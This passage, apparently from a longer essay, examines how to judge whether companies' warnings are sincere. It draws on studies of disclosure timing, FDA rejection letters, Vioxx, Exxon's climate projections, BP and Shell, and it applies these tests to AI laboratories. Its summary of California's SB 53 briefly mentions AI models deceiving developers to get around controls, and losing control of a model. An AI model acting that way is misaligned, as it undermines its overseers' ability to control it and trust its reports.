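Studies that make this comparison have produced conflicting results. Jeffrey Doyle and Matthew Magilke (2009) examined companies that switched their announcement times and found no sign of opportunism. With a larger sample, deHaan and colleagues found that companies switching to a Friday, a busier day or an after-hours slot reported worse surprises than in the previous quarter. Companies switching the other way reported better surprises, so managers appear to draw attention to good news as well as hide bad news.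 Inaccurate records may explain part of the conflict. Databases listed different times for between 2% and 22% of announcements, depending on the sample, and such errors can obscure a small effect.

Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, considered the weekday and the hour together. They found that companies released the worst news on Friday evenings, and concluded that the timing looked opportunistic only then. After these announcements, insiders traded in the direction of the news and major restructurings were more likely. The companies were also less likely to hold conference calls. They could have chosen Friday evening to avoid analysts' questions, even if just as many people read the results.

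Friday evenings account for only about 1% of American announcements, so a study that treats all Fridays alike mixes a few suspicious releases with many ordinary ones. The Friday-evening result also conflicts with the broader finding that managers use after-hours slots on any day to hide bad news. Releasing results after hours can have an innocent purpose, since it gives investors all night to read them before trading resumes. Lyle, Rigsby and colleagues (2018) found that share prices absorbed news released after the close faster than news released before the market opened.

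The American pattern may not hold elsewhere. Brandner, Theissen and Palan (2023), in *Earnings Announcement Timing in Selected Equity Markets*, found no evidence that large companies in France, Germany, Japan or the UK saved bad news for particular weekdays. In Japan, they could also study the hour of release, and again found no strategic timing. The Japanese companies made 27% of their announcements on Fridays, more than on any other day, so a Friday release there is hardly suspicious. However, all the companies studied belonged to major stock indices, and smaller ones might find it easier to escape notice.

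An AI laboratory's warning is best compared with its own routine announcements. If the laboratory publishes everything on Thursday mornings after briefing reporters, a warning published in the same way shows nothing about its motives. If it normally briefs reporters but posts one alarming test result late on a Friday without telling anyone, the change needs explaining.

### Data breaches on busy news days

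Earnings announcements mainly concern investors, but when a company leaks its customers' data, those customers need to know quickly. Legal deadlines often give the company weeks to choose when to disclose the breach. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) investigated whether companies disclose breaches when other news is likely to draw attention away from them. Their sample covered more than 8,000 breaches at listed American companies between 2008 and 2018, according to Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022).

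The researchers used the Wall Street Journal to measure how crowded the business news was each day. They focused on crowding that companies could have predicted, such as when many others were due to report earnings, because a company can't plan around a surprise. When predictable crowding was one standard deviation above average, companies announced 4.44% more breaches. The tendency was stronger for breaches that were severe, had internal causes, or exposed health data or login details.

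Companies had a financial reason to prefer busy days. The median fall in a company's market value was $347 million when news crowding was average, but only $85 million when it was one standard deviation higher. The breaches disclosed on busy days probably weren't just milder, because companies timed their disclosures more when the breach was severe. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures* found that good news released on the same day could also offset the fall in share price. Each positive report beyond the usual number could add 0.47% to the return.

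The breach study is good evidence that some companies choose their dates strategically. But companies announce only about 104 breaches on a busy day for every 100 on an average day, and most of those 104 would probably have come out that day anyway. A breach disclosure in the middle of earnings season is therefore almost no evidence that a particular company was hiding anything.

### Hidden and publicized warnings

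Companies bury news that they expect to hurt them and have little reason to bury advertising, so a buried warning is more likely to be one that the company believes. Suppose companies bury 20% of their sincere warnings and 2% of their promotional ones. Burying a warning would then be evidence of sincerity, with a likelihood ratio of 10. Sincerity doesn't make the company's conduct good, since it may believe its customers are in danger and still hope that they don't notice the warning.

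Publicity is much weaker evidence of insincerity than a quiet release is of sincerity. On the same figures, companies publicize 80% of sincere warnings and 98% of promotional ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80/98, or about 0.82. If a warning had an even chance of being sincere, publicity would lower that chance to about 45%.

Publicity shows that a company is willing to have people hear the news, but its motive may be to warn them or to profit from their attention. A food company that has sold contaminated baby formula needs every parent to hear about it, and may accept a fall in its share price to reach them. In *The Dark Side of Investor Conferences*, Bushee, Taylor and Zhu found that managers published more voluntary disclosures in the ten days before investor conferences, when attention was high, and that the increase was larger when insiders sold shares just before the conference. These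 disclosures were not risk warnings, but a manager who expected a frightening announcement to raise the share price would have the same reason to make it when attention was high.

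## The gap between knowing and telling: drug makers and oil companies

Researchers who study earnings usually have to infer whether a company delayed bad news, but for some drug makers and oil companies, outsiders can establish when the company learned of it. Regulators date their letters rejecting drugs, and companies first see a clinical trial's results on a particular day. In American lawsuits, each side can make the other hand over internal emails and memos (a procedure called discovery), and journalists and historians have found more in archives. These records also show what the company knew, so researchers can compare its public and private statements.

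### Rejection letters and press releases

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and may recommend fixes. Until 2025, the agency normally kept these letters confidential while a drug remained unapproved, so the public depended on the company's account. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) contrasts this policy with that of the European Medicines Agency, which has to publish its reasons.

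FDA staff could read both the agency's rejection letters and the companies' press releases about them. For *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), a team led by Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, examined all 61 first rejection letters that the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research issued from August 2008 to June 2013. The team divided the letters into 687 statements and checked whether the companies' press releases covered the same issues.

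The press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. The share was about the same for statements about whether the drug was safe (15%) and whether it worked (16%). Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13 they issued one that gave none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters reported that patients who took the drug had died at a higher rate than those who did not, and only one company mentioned this.

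Companies mostly omitted information rather than inventing it. Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the information in the press releases was typically accurate. Companies were most forthcoming about requests for a new clinical trial, which they mentioned in 19 of 32 cases. Clinical Informatics News suggests that such a request makes a rejection look better because the company can describe a clear path to approval.

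Karst and Torrente (2015), two lawyers who write about FDA regulation, objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that the study did not examine which of the FDA's reasons were important to investors. They also called the agency "hardly unbiased", since it had wanted to publish the letters for years. The first objection weakens the 14% figure, because the average letter contained about 11 statements and a press release that named only the two decisive problems would match just 18% of them. But it does not explain why companies left out the deaths. Seven letters is a small number, but a higher death rate is important to anyone who might take the drug, whatever it does to the share price.

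Companies sometimes told investors more than they told the press. Karst and Torrente note that companies mentioned 33 of the letters in both a press release and a securities filing, and that 7 of those filings included more of the FDA's reasons than the press release did. In BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures*, the lawyer Rachel Turow explains that securities rules require companies to disclose less than the letters contain. A company can therefore omit much of a letter without breaking those rules.

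The FDA sometimes rejects an application at an earlier stage, by refusing to start reviewing it. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 103 such refusals. Companies announced only 16 of them and disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons, about 5%. The median delay before an announcement was five days. Measuring only that delay would make drug makers look prompt, because it leaves out the 87 refusals that companies never announced.

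### After the FDA began publishing its letters

In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters and accused companies of often misrepresenting its reasons for rejecting their drugs. All the letters were for drugs it had since approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, pointed out that most were already public. The FDA made a bigger change that September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly.

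A company gains less by leaving out the FDA's reasons for rejecting a drug if investors will soon read them anyway. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's advice to drug makers, warns that the new policy may expose them to more lawsuits over incomplete statements. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, recalls a company that kept insisting it needed more clarity about why the FDA had rejected its drug. She later obtained the rejection letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, which showed that the FDA had been clear and consistent. Baral's impression is that companies now disclose more, though she has not seen a formal study. When the FDA rejected a drug from Disc Medicine in February 2026, the company published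 the letter with its announcement.

The FDA has applied the policy inconsistently. It stopped publishing new letters in April 2026 after an unnamed drug maker petitioned against the practice, then resumed in July with 14 letters, Fierce Biotech reported. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause. But by December 2 the agency had posted two letters from that same month, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

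One of these letters went to Summit Therapeutics, which received its rejection on Friday, November 13, and announced it that Sunday. The company explained that the FDA wanted a statistically significant improvement in survival, and added that no approved treatment for the same patients had shown such an improvement. It disclosed the rejection within two days, so its timing gives little to criticize. Anyone can now read the letter to check whether the explanation was complete.

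### Late reports of side effects

Drug makers also have to pass on reports of harm from drugs already on sale. About 85% of reports from patients, doctors and others go to the manufacturer, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. If the event is serious and unexpected, the manufacturer has 15 days to forward the report to the FDA.

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined reports from January 2004 to June 2014. Manufacturers missed the reporting deadline in fewer than 10% of cases, but were more likely to miss it when the patient had died. Karaca-Mandic says in *Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the findings probably understate the problem, because the study could not include events that manufacturers never reported.

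The pattern is suspicious because manufacturers would presumably most like to postpone reports of deaths. However, deaths may also take longer to investigate, and a report does not establish that the drug was to blame. A careful safety department checking medical records and a dishonest one stalling would both file late. Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, notes in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* that no company had faced disciplinary action for missing the deadline. Manufacturers still met it more than 90% of the time.

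### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx is a harder case because people still dispute what its maker, Merck, believed, even though lawsuits have made much of the company's private correspondence public. Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. It tested this in a trial called VIGOR, which gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen.

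| Date | What Merck had learned | What it made public |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Patients in VIGOR had more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen | A press release reported fewer clotting problems on naproxen, and credited naproxen's effect on the blood |
| November 2000 | The total was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen | An article in the New England Journal of Medicine counted only 17 on Vioxx |
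| April and May 2001 | In two trials involving Alzheimer's disease, 34 patients died on Vioxx and 12 on a placebo | A press release reaffirmed the "favorable cardiovascular safety" of Vioxx |
| September 2004 | Another trial, APPROVe, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx as on a placebo | Merck withdrew Vioxx about a week after learning the result |

Merck disclosed the difference in heart attacks between Vioxx and naproxen within weeks of learning about it. The dispute is mostly about how Merck explained it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and Merck publicly favored the second explanation. That explanation had some basis, since naproxen reduces blood clotting, much as aspirin does. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart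 attacks, far more than aspirin prevents.

Some of Merck's private documents cast doubt on whether it believed this explanation. On March 9, 2000, its head of research, Edward Scolnick, emailed colleagues that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and that the way the drug worked was responsible, as they had feared. Merck's defense was that this was a first reaction, which Scolnick revised after looking at the evidence on naproxen. The email is compatible with both accounts, and choosing between them would require knowing what he and his colleagues wrote over the following months.

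There is a similar dispute over the three missing heart attacks. In December 2005, the journal's editors announced that at least two of the article's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. The authors answered that the three had occurred after the trial's planned cutoff date for counting heart attacks. The editors were not satisfied, partly because the cutoff for stomach problems, where Vioxx did well, was a month later.

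The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials look worse for Merck. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had worked as experts for people suing the company, reported in JAMA in 2008 that by April 2001 Merck had internally counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to the drug and 12 among those assigned to a placebo. That July it gave the FDA figures of 29 and 17, which left out many of the deaths that occurred after patients had stopped taking the drug. Merck denied misleading the agency. Leaving out such deaths can be legitimate, but Merck had done the calculation both ways and sent the FDA the more reassuring result.

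In September 2001 the FDA wrote to Merck that its public claim of favorable cardiovascular safety was "simply incomprehensible" in view of the VIGOR trial. The drug's label did not describe the heart attacks until April 2002, about two years after Merck learned of them.

Investors later sued, arguing that Merck had not believed its own explanation about naproxen. In 2010 the US Supreme Court allowed the case to continue, ruling only that the investors had sued in time. Merck settled with them in 2016 for $830 million. In 2007 it had agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from patients and their families, without admitting fault. The APPROVe trial had shown that the drug was dangerous, but it could not show what executives had believed in 2000, and because Merck settled with the investors, no jury decided the question.

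### Exxon's climate projections

In 2015, journalists found internal documents in which scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), tested the accuracy of the company's forecasts. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by its employees and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them and taken the other four from outside research.

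The researchers compared each projection with observed temperatures through 2019. Ten of the 16, or 63%, were statistically consistent with the warming that occurred. Some graphs contained several projections for different levels of emissions. If each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12, or 83%, were consistent. Adjusting for actual carbon dioxide emissions gave results between these two figures. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

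The researchers also gave each projection a skill score by comparing its error with that of a forecast of no temperature change. For example, if the no-change forecast was off by 0.8°C and the projection by 0.2°C, the projection would score 75% because its error was three quarters smaller. The 16 projections averaged 67%. The three that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

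| Subject | What company scientists had concluded | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Projections with a margin of error of about 21%, which ruled out zero warming | In 1999, its chief executive called projections the work of unproven models or "sheer speculation" |
| When people could detect human-caused warming | Around 2000, give or take five years, in reports from 1979 to 1985 | In 2004, it stated that uncertainty still limited judgments about the human role |
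| Global cooling | In 1977, an Exxon scientist told the management committee to expect a period hotter than any in 150,000 years | In 2001, a press release recalled that people in the 1970s had worried about cooling |
| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | An extra 1.3°C of warming, in a 1982 projection | In 2015, its next chief executive said that the models "simply are not that good" |

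The scientists' confidence at the time is more relevant to the executives' sincerity than the accuracy of the forecasts. Nobody in 1982 could know how well a projection would match the temperatures of 2019, and an executive might have honestly distrusted a forecast that turned out to be right. Supran and colleagues found that the company's scientists never suggested to management that human-caused warming would not happen, and that they reported about as much uncertainty as academics did. A 1988 internal memo nevertheless proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in public.

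Exxon published some of its climate science, whereas a drug maker might keep a rejection letter secret. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were scientific publications, the earliest from 1985, and one of Exxon's 1985 projections had a skill score of 99%. Climate scientists could read this work, but the chief executive told the general public that reliable forecasts were impossible. Measuring disclosure lag would not capture this contradiction, because the company disclosed its findings to specialists within a few years and kept contradicting them elsewhere for decades.

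The internal projections date from 1977 to 1985, but most of the public statements in the comparison came after 1995, when different people ran the company. Not having read a 1982 memo would be a weak defense for the chief executive in 2000, because the evidence for warming was much stronger by then, and the company's own scientists were still publishing projections of it in 2003.

ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, rejected the study. A spokesman said people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and the company has accused its critics of presenting honest internal debate as a disinformation campaign. It also cited a 2019 ruling by a New York judge, who found that the company had not misled investors and praised its employees' diligence. That trial concerned how the company had accounted for the cost of future climate regulation, and the judge stressed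 that it was a securities case rather than a climate case. The ruling therefore does little to explain why the chief executive dismissed models that the company's scientists relied on.

Supran and colleagues are not neutral either. They disclose in the paper that two of them had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares. Their study also received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has supported climate campaigns. These ties are a reason to check the choice of public statements, since a critic can select the most embarrassing ones from several decades, but they give little reason to doubt the scoring of the projections, which other people can repeat.

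### BP's oil spill and Shell's reserves

In other cases, the public statement and the private documents contain figures for the same quantity, which makes them easier to compare. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people in April 2010, oil poured from a BP well into the Gulf of Mexico. BP told investors that the flow was up to 5,000 barrels a day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that the company had internal data indicating possible flows of up to 146,000. A government team eventually estimated the flow at between 52,700 and 62,200. BP paid $525 million in 2012 to settle the SEC's case.

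BP's private documents contained a wide range of flow estimates, the highest more than twice the true figure, rather than one correct answer that the company hid. BP gave the public a number near the bottom of that range without mentioning the rest. A company can be guilty of misleading people even when a jury does not find that a particular executive lied. BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over what it had told lawmakers about the flow, but in 2015 a jury acquitted David Rainey, a former BP executive, of lying to investigators about how he had produced his estimates.

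In February 2002, Shell's head of exploration and production, Walter van de Vijver, warned fellow executives that some of the company's oil and gas reserves might not meet the SEC's rules. In November 2003, he emailed the chairman that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the reserves. Shell announced in January 2004 that it had overstated its proved reserves by 3.9 billion barrels, about a fifth of the total. The disclosure lag was therefore nearly two years if it began with the warning, or two months if it began with the email. Shell paid $120 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying the agency's findings.

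### Comparing private documents with public statements

These cases support testing a warning's sincerity by comparing the content and dates of a company's private documents and public warnings, rather than by guessing at motives. The content matches if executives describe roughly the same danger to each other as to the public, with about the same confidence. The dates match if the concern appears in private documents before the company announces it, and if any delay has a plausible explanation, such as checking the result.

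Private documents are good evidence of what a company believes if the company uses them to make decisions. One of Exxon's 1982 projections came from forecasting that its Corporate Planning Department commissioned for its work on future technology. Exxon had reason to want that forecasting to be accurate, since misleading its own planners would lead to bad plans. A memo that someone wrote to protect himself from blame is weaker evidence, because he may have exaggerated his concern.

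One objection to the test is that the famous cases are probably the worst ones. Outsiders see a company's files mainly after something has gone wrong and someone has sued. Suppose 1,000 companies discover a danger and 100 of them conceal it. If lawsuits expose the files of half the concealers but only 2% of the honest companies, the public will see the files of 50 concealers and 18 honest companies. Concealment will appear in 74% of the known cases, although only 10% of the companies practiced it.

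The FDA studies avoid this selection problem because they covered every rejection letter of a given type in a period, not only those that led to lawsuits. They suggest that companies ordinarily omit most of the bad news, at least in press releases about rejected drugs. No similar study exists for oil companies, so the Exxon, BP and Shell cases don't show how often such companies conceal a danger. Selection matters less in judging whether Shell concealed its problem, because that depends on Shell's own documents.

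Lawyers also choose which documents to show a court, and they might present ten damaging emails out of a million. Supran and colleagues used all the relevant internal Exxon documents they could find, 32 in total, including some from an archive the company had published. But these were only the documents that had become public, and files that remain private might contain more doubt about warming, or less.

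Another objection is that people within a company disagree, and its documents record their arguments as well as the conclusions. Suppose 50 engineers work on a perfectly safe product and each has a 5% chance of writing an alarmed memo about it. If they form their views independently, the chance of at least one such memo is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Lawyers could then show that someone had warned the company about almost any product it sold.

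One alarmed memo is therefore weak evidence of what a company believed. The evidence is stronger if the memo's author had the authority to act, if other people reached the same conclusion, or if the company changed its plans because of it. Van de Vijver ran the division whose reserves he was describing, and Shell soon corrected the figures. Exxon circulated its 1982 briefing widely among managers, and ten internal reports estimated when warming would become detectable. Scolnick was also senior, but he wrote his email just after seeing the results, so it doesn't establish on its own what Merck believed four years later.

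### Applying the test to AI laboratories

Critics usually accuse AI laboratories of the opposite fault, exaggerating the danger in public. The test still applies, but the suspicious mismatch is the reverse of Exxon's. Exxon's scientists were confident in private while its executives expressed doubt in public. If a laboratory's warnings were only promotional, its executives might sound alarmed in interviews while the laboratory rated the risk as low in its internal assessments.

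The dates matter here too. Suppose a laboratory announces in May that its new model could help criminals attack banks. If its safety team reported the risk in March and executives then argued about whether to release the model, the warning was probably sincere, even if the marketing department made full use of it. The warning would look promotional if the marketing department proposed a frightening announcement in March and nobody asked the safety team to look for evidence until April.

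Such documents could shift the odds of sincerity much more than a launch date does. Suppose that 80% of sincere warnings follow internal documents that express the same concern, compared with 15% of promotional ones. Finding such documents would multiply the odds by 80/15 and raise an even chance of sincerity to 84%. Finding none after a thorough search would multiply the odds by 20/85 and lower an even chance to 19%. The launch-week timing in the earlier example lowered an even chance only to 46%.

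Outsiders currently have few such documents from AI laboratories. A leaked draft is less useful if it was meant for publication, as the draft announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was. Employees who expect leaks or lawsuits may also write their private messages with the public in mind. Because staff at AI laboratories disagree about the danger, one calm email would prove little about their employer, just as one alarmed memo proves little about an oil company.

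Researchers should also apply the test to each danger separately, because a company may exaggerate one and conceal another. An AI laboratory might talk constantly about human extinction, which nobody can sue it for yet, while saying nothing about internal tests in which its current chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Its documents could show that it overstated its concern about extinction and hid what it knew about the chatbot, but averaging the two results would make the company look honest.

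## Warnings the law requires: risk factors, data breaches and Anthropic's prospectus

AI laboratories can keep most of their files private, but a company that sells shares to the American public must describe its risks in writing, and investors can sue over what it leaves out. Although lying in these documents is expensive, most of the warnings in them are poor evidence of what executives believe, because a company has far more to lose by omitting a risk than by listing one that nobody there takes seriously.

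### The rules for a first share sale

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the SEC first asked for risk factors in 1964, in guidance for companies offering "speculative" securities. It required them for all offerings in 1982 and in annual and quarterly reports in 2005. The current rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment in them speculative or risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Each risk needs its own heading, and risks that could apply to any business go at the end. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary.

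Companies take these rules seriously because of Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. If a registration document such as the S-1 contains an untrue statement of material fact or omits a material fact that it should have included, investors can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If a company sells 10 million shares at $50, and the price falls to $20 after news of a danger that the company left out, investors can claim up to $30 a share, or $300 million, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. Directors and the banks that handled the sale can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

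Established companies have more legal protection when they talk about the future. In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts. Investors generally lose a suit over a failed forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbor doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares. The usual explanation is that investors have no history of public reports by which to judge a new company's promises, and the sellers have an unusually strong reason to exaggerate.

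A company going public can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine that specific warnings can neutralize an optimistic forecast. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The sellers had said they believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but they had also warned of strong competition in Atlantic City and the casino's lack of operating history. The court added that vague, all-purpose warnings would not have been enough.

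### Why companies list almost everything

Adding a risk factor costs very little compared with a lawsuit. Suppose a paragraph about an unlikely danger costs $10,000 in lawyers' time and lowers the chance of losing a $300 million case by one in 10,000. The paragraph saves $30,000 on average, so the company should include it even if its executives find the danger far-fetched.

Such a warning is therefore weak evidence that a company's executives believe in the danger. Suppose 98% of companies whose executives believe in a danger list it, and so do 90% of companies whose executives don't. If the probability that the executives believe in it started at 50%, finding the warning in the prospectus would raise it to only 52%. An omission would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability from 50% to 17%, although a company might also omit a danger because it wants to hide it.

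A warning that a company lists purely for legal protection counts as promotional, even though it isn't meant to sell anything.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, complained about this incentive in a February 2026 speech, saying that companies have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026). Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) reports that he has suggested a shared list of common hazards, such as natural disasters, that companies could refer to instead of repeating, and a safe harbor for companies that fail to disclose the effects of publicized events. If companies no longer had to list everything, their choice of what to list would be better evidence of what worries them.

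### What investors learn from risk factors

Risk factors tell investors something on average. John Campbell and four colleagues (2014) used lists of keywords to measure how much companies wrote about different kinds of risk in annual reports from 2005 to 2008, the first years of the requirement. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and the kind of risk they emphasized matched the kind they faced. A company with a lot of debt, for example, would be expected to write more about financial risk. Share prices and their later volatility also reflected the disclosures. These results show that risk factors follow real differences between companies, but they can't establish whether executives believed any particular warning.

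Specific warnings seem to be more useful than vague ones. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money in each risk section, and divided the total by the number of words. "Cyberattacks could harm our business" would score zero. "In March 2026, attackers stole customer records from our Dublin office, which cost us $4 million" would score 0.19, because it has three such details in 16 words. The stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with higher scores, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. Part of the market's reaction may have been to the events themselves, since a company that has just suffered a theft has more details to give.

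However, annual reports have been getting longer and less specific. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They sorted the text into 150 topics, and three of them, including risk factors, accounted for almost all the growth. Boilerplate, standard wording that many companies share, became more common over the same period.

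Making risk factors compulsory may also have made them less useful for telling companies apart. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) compared warnings before and after the 2005 rule. While the warnings were voluntary, companies more likely to be sued gave more of them, updated them more often and made them easier to read. Their warnings were also more informative about risk than those of other companies, but the other companies caught up after the rule.

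A change in wording can be informative even when the warning itself is not. Lawyers usually start from last year's text, so an edit suggests that someone had a reason to make it. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen (2020) compared companies' reports with their earlier ones. Investors who bought shares in companies that kept their wording and bet against those that changed it would have earned abnormal returns of up to 1.88% a month. Changes to the risk factors were especially good predictors of returns.

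### AI in annual reports

For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American-listed companies for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In a random sample of 385 matches, only two were not about AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

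About 26% of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the section describing their business. That is three fifths of the companies that listed AI as a risk. Only 7% did the reverse. A tutoring company might reasonably fear chatbots without using any, but lawyers copying a fashionable warning would also produce this pattern. The average company had just 2.7 different sentences about AI risk.

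The researchers also read 444 sentences from 50 companies' reports for 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many warnings were generic or gave no details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. The rise to 43% is therefore better evidence that securities lawyers had come to treat AI as a standard subject than that executives had come to fear it.

### Dangers that had already happened

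Companies sometimes make the opposite mistake and describe a danger as possible after it has happened. If a restaurant owner tells a buyer that a kitchen fire could close the restaurant, the buyer will probably assume that there hasn't just been one.

In March 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private information to outside developers since 2015. Its legal and policy staff warned executives that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. In its April and July quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those factors already mentioned possible security problems. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw in October, and shareholders sued. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that warning only of a possible harm can mislead investors if the harm has already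 occurred. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

Facebook, now Meta, faced a similar suit. By December 2015, it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, but its annual report for 2016 presented the misuse of data as something that could happen. Facebook argued that a warning about the future implies nothing about the past. The same appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. The Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without settling the question. Facebook separately paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over the same kind of statement, again without admitting the allegations.

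In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies that hackers had broken into through compromised software from another company, SolarWinds.

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It called the risk of a breach hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | It mentioned access to a limited number of emails, but not to at least 145 shared files |
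| Check Point | $995,000 | It described the intrusions and their risks in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of code the hackers stole or how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they accessed |

The four companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. Two of the SEC's five commissioners objected that the agency was second-guessing companies that had been victims of a crime. A judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself in July 2024, including the claim about the company's risk factors, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. A company therefore can't be sure how much it must update a warning after an incident.

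These cases show that readers can learn little from "could" in a risk factor about whether the danger has already occurred. Almost any company can write that something might go wrong. But the cases also give lawyers a reason to write "has" when they know of an incident, so a statement in the past tense deserves more attention, because it usually describes an event the company has investigated.

### Deadlines for bad news

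Companies also withhold attacks altogether. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with ones they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones. The researchers concluded that managers withhold the more severe attacks. They estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. Investors may have been reacting partly to the concealment, in which case the withheld attacks were less severe than the 3.6% fall suggests.

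A 2023 SEC rule limits this choice by giving companies four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident. The four days are counted from when the company decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers it. For example, a company that finds a breach on March 2, 2026, and judges it material on March 20 has until March 26 to report it. A filing on March 26 would be on time, even though it comes 24 days after the company found the breach. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in judging whether an incident is material. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

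California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also sets deadlines for AI companies. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Critical incidents include losing control of a model, if this results in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

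Reporting on the deadline is almost no evidence of a company's sincerity, because the company would have to report by then whether or not it believed in the danger. A report well before the deadline could be informative, but outsiders will rarely see the dates, because the California reports are confidential and the state plans to publish only anonymized annual summaries.

SB 53 affects launches more visibly. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it releases the model, and the largest developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A warning in the report will appear around launch day whether or not the developer believes it, so its date is almost no evidence about sincerity (the likelihood ratio is about 1). The law also gives developers some reason not to exaggerate, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic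 risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

### What Anthropic told investors

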